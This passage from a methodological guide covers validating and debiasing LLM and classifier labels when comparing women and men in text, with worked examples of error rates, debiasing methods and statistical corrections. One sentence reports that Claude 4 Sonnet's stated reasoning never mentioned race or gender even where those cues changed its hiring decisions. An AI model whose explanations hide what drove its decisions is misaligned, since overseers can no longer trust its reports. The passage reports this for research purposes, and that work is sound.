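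Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a true positive rate to within 5 percentage points requires 199 positive texts if the rate is 0.85 and 320 if it is 0.70. If 20 percent of texts are positive, a researcher would need to label about 1,000 texts in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Anglin also found that the textbook confidence interval is unreliable for small samples and high rates, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If the model found 34 of 40 angry posts by men and 28 of 40 by women, the Wilson intervals would be 71 to 93 percent for men and 55 to 82 percent for women.

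Posts by the same person make the sample less informative, because a model may do consistently well or badly on one person's style. Anglin gives a formula for the adjustment:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

Here B is the average number of relevant texts per author, and ρ measures how similar the model's performance is within each author's texts. The Truth Social study had only 30 women. If they had written 200 angry posts, about 7 each, and ρ were 0.1, those posts would provide as much information as about 128 independent posts. It is therefore better to label a few posts by each of many authors than many posts by each of a few, if the corpus has enough authors.

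These numbers are larger than those usually recommended. Kotte suggests that as few as 50 to 100 labelled texts can reveal serious distortion, and *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends starting with a couple of hundred and putting quality before quantity. Samples of that size would reveal an error as large as Mistral's 32-point overestimate of hate speech, but they would often miss a difference between women and men.

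A researcher can also choose the sample size by simulation. *Quantifying Organizational Environmental Action from Web Data and Large Language Models* (2026) simulated 200,000 samples at each size from 700 to 1,400 texts, in steps of 50. It used 1,200 texts, which gave an 80 percent chance of detecting the level of agreement being tested for. The same method works for detecting a difference in error rates between genders.

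### Other prompts and other models

A validation result applies only to the prompt and model that produced it. Kotte tried four prompts, including one that stressed safety and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 percent depending on the prompt, while the true share was 67.5 percent. Zephyr's estimate of hate speech was perfect with one prompt, but the other three prompts gave 36.6 to 47.0 percent.

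A researcher can test whether the gender gap in errors is stable by running every combination of prompt and model on the same validation texts. The researcher should decide in advance how to choose the main prompt and model, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever produces the expected finding. Agreement between models is only weak evidence that a result is right, because models can make the same errors. All three of Kotte's models underestimated opposition to abortion under every prompt, and all 18 classifiers in the TalkLife study missed more emotion in men's posts than in women's.

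### The ValiTex checklist

In *ValiTex*, Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) put such checks into a general checklist for measuring social science concepts in text. They ask for three kinds of evidence: substantive (the measure has a sound basis in theory), structural (the model and its output behave sensibly) and external (the measure agrees with independent information). They add robustness checks and mark each step as recommended or optional, depending on the method. The table gives examples for a prompted model.

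| Part of the checklist | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Explain how the concept appears in text | Try coding some texts by hand |
| Structural | Compare errors across known subgroups | Change texts slightly and check the labels, as in a gender swap test |
| External | Compare the labels with human labels | Predict a real-world outcome |
| Robustness | Rerun with different settings | Rerun with a different method |

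Birkenmaier and colleagues illustrate the checklist with a study by Samory and colleagues, who trained classifiers to detect sexism in social media posts. For substantive evidence, Samory's team reviewed definitions and survey scales from psychology, then wrote a codebook with four dimensions of sexism, including "behavioral expectations" and "endorsement of inequality". They also made small edits that turned sexist sentences into non-sexist ones.

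For structural evidence, the team inspected the words that most influenced each classifier and used regression to find which messages their best model got wrong. For external evidence, they compared the labels with human ones. They then repeated the analysis with simpler methods and other data sets.

This was unusually thorough, but a study comparing women and men would need more. Birkenmaier and colleagues list the type of model, the source of the data and how far the coders had agreed as the factors from the error analysis, so the example doesn't show whether the classifier worked equally well on women's and men's posts. The subgroup comparison that the checklist recommends would show this if the researcher chose gender as the subgroup.

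Another recommended step, comparing average scores across known groups and judging whether they look plausible, is risky in a study of gender because a result that matches a stereotype will look plausible even if the model's bias produced it. Rerunning the analysis with a different model seems too important to be optional, given how much gender bias varies between models.

Birkenmaier and colleagues advise against measuring with closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, because companies can change them without notice. A researcher who uses one anyway should record the version and repeat the validation by gender whenever the version changes.

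### Whose labels count as correct?

All these error rates depend on the gold labels, and people often disagree about concepts such as sexism. There is mixed evidence on whether women and men consistently disagree with each other. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 19 women and 24 men relabel 1,600 texts from two data sets. Men were more likely to call a text sexist, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

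Attitudes predicted the labels better than gender did. Annotators who scored high on hostility to feminist demands, or on support for social hierarchy, labelled fewer texts as sexist than those with moderate scores. But agreement between annotators was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.02, and that much noise could hide a real gender difference. By majority vote, the new annotators marked 503 texts as sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 in the original data, so changing the annotators raised the rate from 22 to 31 percent.

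*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines a much larger data set of English and Spanish tweets. Annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8 percent of the variation in sexism labels, far less than the content of the tweets did.

Individual annotators also differ widely in how often they label text as sexist. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 348 annotators of the English tweets labelled from 10.5 to 93.0 percent of their tweets as sexist. Part of this range arises because different groups of annotators labelled different tweets. But in *What Majority Labels Hide*, one annotator labelled 33.2 percent of the Moroccan comments as sexist and another gave that label to 55.3 percent of the same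 comments. Every annotator in that study scored at least 95 percent on clear test cases, so the two probably had different thresholds for borderline comments.

Such differences can create a false gap in the gold labels themselves. If the stricter of those two annotators had labelled only men's comments and the other only women's, men would have appeared 22 points more sexist even if both sets of comments were equally sexist. Giving each annotator the same mix of women's and men's texts prevents this.

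Majority votes can also hide disagreement between women and men. The annotators for each Arabic dialect were two men and one woman, so whenever the men agreed, the woman's label made no difference. With only one woman per dialect, a researcher also can't separate the effect of gender from personal opinion. A researcher who expects women and men to disagree should recruit several of each and keep every individual label.

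Whose labels to trust depends on what the study measures. If it measures what women experience as sexist online, women's labels are the standard, even when men disagree. If it measures how the public sees a politician's posts, the annotators should resemble that public. If it applies a fixed definition, trained coders should settle disagreements using the codebook. Research teams already make different choices. *Divided by discipline?* describes one team that held several rounds of discussion to make annotators more aware of gender issues, and another that recruited annotators of different ages, occupations and regions.

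When it is unclear whether women's or men's labels should be the standard, the researcher can compute the model's error rates against each. If the model misses a larger share of women's anger than of men's by both standards, the choice of annotators doesn't explain the difference. If it does so by only one, the researcher should report both results.

Prompting a model to answer as a woman is a poor substitute for recruiting women. Mohammadi and colleagues gave models personas that specified gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and found that the personas often failed to bring the models' labels closer to people's and sometimes made them worse.

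## Can the model or the text be altered to remove the bias?

A researcher who finds that a model makes different errors for women and men can try to change the model, the prompt or the texts. Many of these remedies reduce gender bias on at least one test, some with little loss of accuracy. But gender information usually remains in some form, and in some studies the remedy removes what the researcher wants to measure.

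### Removing the gender direction

With embeddings, the simplest remedy is to delete the gender direction that researchers use to score words as masculine or feminine. If v is a word's embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

v − (v · g)g

The product v · g is the word's gender score, so the formula subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along g. Suppose g is (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is (−0.48, 0.80, 0.36). Its gender score is −0.48, which is feminine, and the formula gives

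(−0.48, 0.80, 0.36) − (−0.48) × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.80, 0.36)

The new gender score is zero. The last step is to rescale the embedding to length 1.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this method to word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister". Crowdworkers judged 19 percent of the original embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped, compared with 6 percent afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

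Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, instead changed how the embeddings are trained. Their version of GloVe reserves one number in each embedding for gender and penalises gender information in the rest. They tested the embeddings in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, the program's F1 score was 30.2 points higher when the pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation than when it didn't. The gap fell to 20.5 points with the new embeddings and to 16.1 when the researchers also dropped the gender number. F1 on ordinary text fell only from 66.5 to 65.9.

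But Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that both methods left most of the gender information in place. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the original embeddings, excluding words gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender associations of 99.9 percent of the words before Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment and 92.5 percent after it. For GloVe, the match was 100 percent with ordinary training and 85.6 percent with the gender-neutral version. A classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the associations of 4,000 others, with 89 percent accuracy for the treated word2vec embeddings and 97 percent for gender-neutral GloVe.

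The associations remain because words mostly stay close to the same words as before. Suppose "receptionist" is (−0.60, 0.80, 0) and "engineer" is (0.48, 0.36, 0.80). Removing the gender direction lowers the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.93 to 0.91. The similarity of "nurse" and "engineer" rises from 0.35 to 0.75, but "nurse" is still closer to "receptionist". A classifier that has learned a stereotype about receptionists can therefore still apply it to nurses.

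Some of the remaining similarity may be legitimate. The masculine words that Gonen and Goldberg list include "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", so the clusters may partly separate sport from other subjects, and words about sport belong together regardless of gender. The test also used only the most strongly gendered words. But a classifier can use these groupings whether or not they are legitimate, so a gender score of zero does not guarantee equal errors.

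A historian of stereotypes can't use this remedy, because "nurse" and "engineer" would both score zero in 1910 and in 1990. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend the neutral embeddings as a default, but accept that the original ones could be useful where gender associations carry information. Zhao and colleagues point out that social science needs some of this information, so their method keeps it in a separate number. A historian would still have to check that number against surveys or census data, because the altered training procedure also affects it.

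Removing the gender direction makes more sense when the gender association is a nuisance. In the earlier example of a model whose power and masculinity directions have a cosine of 0.3, a man's name scored 0.06 higher on power than a woman's in the same sentence. Removing the gender direction eliminates this false gap, but it also removes 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) of any real difference along the power direction. With a cosine of 0.7, the loss would be 49 percent.

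Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a similar method inside four open language models. At every layer, they moved each word's position along the gender and race directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. When the models screened job applicants, gaps in interview rates between groups fell from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Most of the reported results concern race, for which the original gaps were generally larger.

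This method requires access to a model's internals, so researchers can't use it on closed commercial models. It could also harm some measurements, because a model that can no longer distinguish women from men might be unable to apply a codebook that defines sexism as hostility to women.

### Retraining the classifier

Researchers can also add gender-swapped copies of the training texts and retrain the classifier. If the data contain "She is an idiot" with the label "abusive", they add "He is an idiot" with the same label. The pronoun then no longer helps predict the label.

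*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) tested whether altering the model or the text removes gender bias from classifiers trained on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. Such classifiers can learn to treat the word "woman" as a sign of sexism and flag "You are a good woman". The researchers measured the gender gap on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gendered words. They measured overall performance on real tweets with AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random sexist tweet above a random non-sexist one.

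The table shows results for two types of neural network. A GRU processes a text word by word, while a CNN detects informative short phrases. "Neutral embeddings" are those published by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates for female and male sentences.

| Classifier and remedy | AUC on real tweets | Gap in missed abuse | Gap in false positives |
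|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, no remedy | 0.887 | 30.1 | 25.4 |
| GRU, neutral embeddings | 0.882 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| GRU, swapped copies | 0.879 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GRU, both | 0.873 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| CNN, no remedy | 0.906 | 30.5 | 26.3 |
| CNN, neutral embeddings | 0.902 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| CNN, swapped copies | 0.898 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| CNN, both | 0.895 | 15.7 | 9.6 |

Training on swapped copies worked well for the GRU and lowered its AUC by less than 0.01, but the CNN still had a sizeable gap between women and men. Even with both remedies, the GRU had an AUC of only 0.67 on the template sentences, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Its error rates were nearly equal for women and men, but it still made many errors, and frequent errors make a real difference between the groups look smaller even when the error rates are equal.

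Like the gender swap test, the method assumes that the label should stay the same when the gender changes. Both also deal only with the gender of people described in the text, not the author's, because replacing the pronouns in a woman's post doesn't produce the post a man would have written.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to emotion labels in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They made female and male versions of 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and had six models choose from 26 emotions. Before any remedy, only 4 of 155 comparisons between women and men were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance. But the test ignored the pairing of the captions, so it could have missed small differences.

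Mistral 7B produced one of the four significant differences. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 other captions, using both gender versions of each caption with the same labels, and it produced no significant differences. A drop from one to zero is weak evidence that fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning also nearly doubled the number of emotions the model assigned, from about 3,000 per gender to 5,700. The researchers did not compare these labels with human ones, so the model may have become more or less accurate.

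Balancing the training data is another option. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 training texts about women have the label "sexist", but only 100 of 1,000 texts about men do. A classifier can improve its score by associating women with the label. To prevent this, the researcher can give each text labeled sexist a weight of 0.625 if it is about women and 2.5 if it is about men, so that both groups count as having 250. The remaining texts get a weight of 1.25 if they are about women and 0.83 if they are about men, which keeps the groups the same size. The drawback is that the classifier now depends heavily on the 100 texts about men that are labeled sexist, and any mistakes in their labels count for more.

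Balancing the training data by gender doesn't stop a classifier from learning about gender. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. They then trained a new classifier to guess the author's gender from the network's internal representation of the tweet. This classifier was right 64.0 percent of the time when the training data linked the label to gender, and still 60.1 percent when women and men were equally represented under each label.

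Elazar and Goldberg next tried adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the network's representation of the text, while the network learns both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, but the representation still contained gender information. A new classifier trained on it afterwards predicted gender with 58.5 percent accuracy, only 1.6 points lower than without the adversary. Accuracy on the task itself fell from 77.5 to 75.6 percent. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) notes that typically no single method gives both the best performance and the greatest fairness.

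Adversarial training has a deeper problem in studies that compare women with men, because more effective removal of gender information erases more of any real difference between them. Suppose that 30 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's are joyful, and that both groups post equally often. Someone given only a perfect joy label for each post could guess "woman" for the joyful posts and "man" for the rest, and would be right 55 percent of the time. A representation that revealed nothing about gender therefore couldn't contain an accurate joy label. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this conflict by making the task label equally common for women and men, but a researcher can't assume equal rates in a study designed to find out whether they differ.

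### Masking names and pronouns

Masking hides names and pronouns in the text and leaves the model unchanged. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested this with 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They removed each biography's first sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

With names and pronouns included, a simple word-based classifier recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 percent of those the classifier found. A study using its labels to find surgeons would therefore have undercounted women, even with no other errors.

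Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced these gaps across occupations and left overall accuracy about the same. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and classifiers still did better with women in occupations where most people were women. Classifiers could also still guess gender from the masked biographies, and were right 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time in a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Hiding more words would help, but so many words are correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues consider deleting them all infeasible.

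Anyone who trains a classifier on masked texts should also mask the texts it will label. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unmasked biographies to a network trained on masked ones, it put more attention weight on "she" than a network trained on unmasked text did. The word was not in its training texts, but its pretrained embeddings placed "she" close to words that were.

Masking is safest when the codebook has nothing to do with gender and the label doesn't depend on telling people in the text apart. A model doesn't need a minister's name or pronoun to classify an article as being about the budget. As the tests with public figures showed, masking can also stop a model from using what it learned about a name in training.

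In other studies, masking removes the words a researcher needs to measure. If a program replaces "women" with "people" in "Women are just so sickening", the sentence no longer expresses hatred of women. The words "husband" and "mother" are among the strongest clues to gender, but a researcher needs them to study whether newspapers mention politicians' families more often when the politician is a woman. Researchers can sometimes solve this problem by masking the text for one label and using the original for another.

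### Instructions to ignore gender

The easiest remedy for a prompted model is to add a sentence asking it to be fair. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging, although much of it concerns decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than text annotation.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each decision, covering two genders and four racial groups, and a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They then compared the odds of a "yes" for each version with the odds for the blind one, measuring the difference in logits (log-odds). A difference of 1 logit means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

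| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the first three generally reduced the systematic differences between groups without eliminating them. With the redacted copy, these differences were no longer significant. A comparison of women and men might therefore improve even while the overall rate of "yes" became less accurate.

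But the effect of the instruction on any single question was hard to predict. Without it, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits in a scholarship decision. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

Actually hiding the information works better. Christian and Mazor let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves that could not see the original text. When the models redact the questions properly, gender can't affect the copy's answer. But even when told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if it didn't know them, GPT-4.1 used the copy at most 35 percent of the time, and both models sometimes left in pronouns that revealed gender. For annotation, it is simpler for the researcher to mask the text with a program and send the model only the masked version.

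Instructions didn't help with emotion labels either. Herbert and colleagues added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have" to Mistral's prompt, and the number of emotions with a significant gender difference stayed at one. When they added two example captions, identical except for gender and with the same labels, the number rose to five.

A fairness instruction can also pass a simple test but fail in use. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions and found almost no bias when the prompt contained only a basic hiring task. When they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. In 63 cases where changing the race or gender signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision,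 its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the bias.

An annotation prompt with a long codebook may be just as sensitive to such details, although newer versions of the models in these experiments may follow fairness instructions better.

The wording of the instruction matters too. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) lists prompts that instruct a model to answer in a way that promotes gender equality. Such prompts may suit a chatbot, but a researcher measuring sexism in newspapers needs accurate labels, and a model instructed to promote equality could understate the sexism in a column. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) reports that handwritten instructions to suppress bias lowered the quality of models' responses.

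### Better bias scores, unequal errors

Embeddings that score better on a bias benchmark can make a classifier more biased. The neutral embeddings produced far fewer stereotyped analogies than the originals, but when Park and colleagues used them in the CNN, the gap in false positives grew from 26.3 to 33.7 points.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found the same weak connection when it compared the Word Embedding Association Test with differences in error rates across several tasks and languages. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The paper still describes the test as a good tool for studying bias in human texts, which is how historians use embeddings.

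Two bias scores for the same embeddings can also disagree. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) found that occupations aligned much less with the gender direction in ELMo (average score 0.03) than in word2vec (0.08). But a classifier could predict the gender associations of words from ELMo's embeddings with 86 percent accuracy.

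Benchmarks based on a model's output also have limits. In a test of résumé screening, *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) found that one common measure, the average performance gap, had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.19 with differences in how often models selected candidates from each group. Some other measures correlated more strongly.

A classifier whose labels never change in a gender swap test can still have different error rates for women and men, as in the earlier example of newspapers that mention children more often in articles about women ministers. Suppose that 10 percent of the articles about each gender portray the minister as emotional, and the classifier finds 80 percent of them in each group. It also wrongly labels as emotional 20 percent of the other articles that mention children and 5 percent of those that don't. If 30 percent of the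 other articles about women mention children, compared with 10 percent of those about men, the false positive rate is 9.5 percent for women and 6.5 percent for men. A study using this classifier would report that newspapers portray women ministers as emotional in 16.6 percent of articles and men in 13.9 percent, although the true rates are equal.

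## Can statistical correction rescue a biased measurement?

A researcher can also correct the estimates without changing the model or the texts. If people have correctly labelled a random sample of the study's own texts, this works for a group's average or a regression coefficient, however biased the model is. The correction widens the confidence interval and does not make the labels of individual texts more reliable.

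### Working backwards from the error rates

The oldest correction reverses the formula for the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 article by Rogan and Gladen. Since the measured rate equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A validation sample supplies the two error rates. In the earlier anger example, the classifier found anger in 25 percent of men's posts and 18 percent of women's, although the true rate was 20 percent for both. With separate error rates for each gender, the correction gives

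men: (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

women: (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20

The false gap of 7 points disappears. But if the researcher pools the validation posts and uses one TPR (0.775) and one FPR (0.075) for everyone, the corrected rates are 25 percent for men and 15 percent for women, and the false gap grows to 10 points. The shared FPR cancels when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other, which leaves the measured gap divided by 0.70, the TPR minus the FPR. Correcting with pooled error rates therefore always widens a measured gap, which is right only if the classifier has the same error rates for both groups.

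*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correction can make a biased measurement worse. Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The uncorrected grades put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and a correction that applied the same error rates to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

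Separate error rates removed most of this bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because Mistral could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by the difference between Mistral's TPR and FPR, which was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error. If a classifier does no better than guessing, the two rates are equal and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists a TPR above the FPR as a condition for using the correction.

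Small validation samples cause the same problem even when the classifier is good. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined how often language models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. With an automatic scorer, the measured rate was 11.3 points higher after a prompt that insisted the thing existed than after a neutral prompt. With another language model, used as the reference, the difference was 7.0 points. Correcting the scorer with separate error rates, each estimated from 48 responses, gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 that was too wide to be useful.

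### Correcting a random sample of labels

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a correction that doesn't need the error rates at all. They call it design-based supervised learning. The researcher draws a random sample of texts for experts to label, then replaces every label in the corpus with

pseudo-label = prediction + (R/π) × (gold label − prediction)

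R is 1 if the text has a gold label and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the chance that the researcher selects that text for gold labelling. The prediction can be the model's own label, 1 for angry and 0 for calm.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 posts by each gender and the researcher draws 500 of each at random, so π is 0.05 and 1/π is 20. Posts outside the sample keep the model's label, as do sampled posts that the model labelled correctly. A sampled calm post that the model labelled angry gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a sampled angry post that it labelled calm gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. Each error in the sample represents the 20 similar errors that the researcher would expect in the whole corpus.

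| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the model labels angry, out of 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Expected false positives in the sample of 500 | 40 | 20 |
| Expected missed angry posts in the sample | 15 | 30 |
| Corrected total | 2,500 − 800 + 300 = 2,000 | 1,800 − 400 + 600 = 2,000 |

Both corrected rates are 20 percent. A real sample would contain slightly more or fewer errors than expected, but the estimate is right on average whatever the model's bias. To see why, take one text with gold label y and prediction g. The researcher selects it with probability π, in which case its pseudo-label is g + (y − g)/π, and otherwise its pseudo-label is g. The average over the two possibilities is

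π × [g + (y − g)/π] + (1 − π) × g = g + (y − g) = y

Because the prediction cancels out, g does not have to be accurate, or equally accurate for women and men. The researcher can therefore use the pseudo-labels as the outcome in a regression on gender, and g's errors will not bias the coefficient in a large sample. A pseudo-label of −19 is meaningless for a single post, so the method cannot show which posts are angry.

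Better predictions make the estimate more precise. Egami and colleagues train a small machine learning model on the gold labels to predict the right label from the language model's label, the author's characteristics and anything else known about the text. In the anger example, it would learn to predict 0.68 for a man's post that the language model labels angry, because 68 percent of such posts are actually angry. A text's own gold label must not influence its prediction, so the researcher divides the corpus into groups, usually five, and makes predictions for each group with a model trained on the others. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that the language model's probabilities for all possible labels can be more useful for this prediction than its top choice alone.

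Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 data sets. In one test, GPT-3 labelled 10,000 bills from the US Congress by topic, and a regression related the topic to the sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. Only the corrected estimates and those from human labels alone had reliable confidence intervals. When the two classes of bills were equally common, the typical error was 14 percent smaller with the correction than with human labels alone, and 31 percent smaller when the prompt to GPT-3 included five examples.

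The correction helped less where the model was less accurate. The model labelled about 78 percent of the misinformation texts correctly. With 100 human labels, the typical error in estimating the share of misinformation was 4.3 percentage points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model labelled only 57 percent of texts correctly, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone. The correction still removed a bias of about 35 points from the model's own estimate, but using the 100 human labels alone would also have avoided that bias.

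### How much precision does the model add?

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for the sciences generally that is based on the same idea. To estimate a rate, the researcher averages the model's labels on the texts without gold labels, then subtracts the model's average error on the texts that have them. For men's anger this gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and for women's 0.18 − (−0.02) = 0.20. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The method is almost identical to design-based supervised learning when every text has the same chance of selection and the prediction is the model's own label.

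The 95 percent interval for one group's rate is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

where n is the number of gold-labelled texts and N the number of others. Suppose each gender has 500 gold-labelled posts and 10,000 others. With false positives scored as +1 and misses as −1, as before, the errors have a variance of about 0.108 for men and 0.100 for women. The squared standard errors are

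men: 0.108/500 + 0.188/10,000 = 0.00023

women: 0.100/500 + 0.148/10,000 = 0.00021

Their sum is about 0.00045, and 1.96 times its square root is 0.041, so the interval for the gap is ±4.1 points. The variance of the anger labels is 0.16 for each gender, so the interval from the 500 human labels alone is ±5.0 points.

The improvement is modest because the model's labels are wrong about a tenth of the time, and each error adds noise. A refinement called power tuning reduces this noise by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

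estimate = average gold label + λ × (average model label on other texts − average model label on gold-labelled texts)

When λ is 1 this is the original method, and when λ is 0 it ignores the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* gives the best weight for an average as

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(gold label, model label) / Var(model label)

In the example, the weight λ is 0.61 for men and 0.67 for women, and the interval narrows to ±3.7 points. Design-based supervised learning with well-trained predictions gives the same width. Because λ can fall to zero, a bad model can't make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, at least in large samples.

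| Method | Typical estimate of the gap | 95% interval | Human labels per gender that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 7 points | ±1.1 | not comparable |
| Classical correction by gender | 0 | ±5.5 | 400 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±5.0 | 500 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±4.1 | 715 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0 | ±3.7 | 900 |

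The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but it excludes the true gap of zero. The classical correction does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate error rates, not to estimate directly how common anger is.

Adding more unlabelled posts hardly helps. Even with a million per gender, the tuned interval would be ±3.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 gold labels. To narrow the interval to ±2 points with 10,000 unlabelled posts, a researcher would need about 1,850 gold labels per gender, compared with about 3,070 without the model. Correction therefore reduces hand labelling, but a study of a small gender gap still needs thousands of gold labels, and more if a few prolific authors wrote most of the posts.

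*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four data sets, with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on a data set about misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a more extensive comparison, found even less support for correction, since 1,000 human labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed findings.

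The methods are easy to try because free software exists for all of them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists dsl and ipd for R and ppi_py for Python, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for planning the size of a study.

### Choosing which texts to label

A random sample spends most of its gold labels on texts that the model has already labelled correctly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, developed confidence-driven inference to avoid this. They ask the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, they train a second program to predict the model's error from its stated confidence, and they select each remaining text with a probability proportional to

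√(expected squared error)

A text with a 36 percent chance of a wrong label is then three times as likely to be sent to a human for labeling as one with a 4 percent chance. Dividing by the selection probability π, as in design-based supervised learning, prevents this uneven selection from biasing the estimate. The method also uses power tuning.

Gligorić and colleagues tested statistical correction with GPT-4o on five quantities from three collections of texts: online requests, political news, and headlines about global warming. The table shows the gain from combining 500 human labels with the model's labels. A gain of 30 percent means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a nominal 90 percent interval contained the true value when the researchers used only GPT-4o's labels.

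| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random selection | Intervals containing the truth, model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
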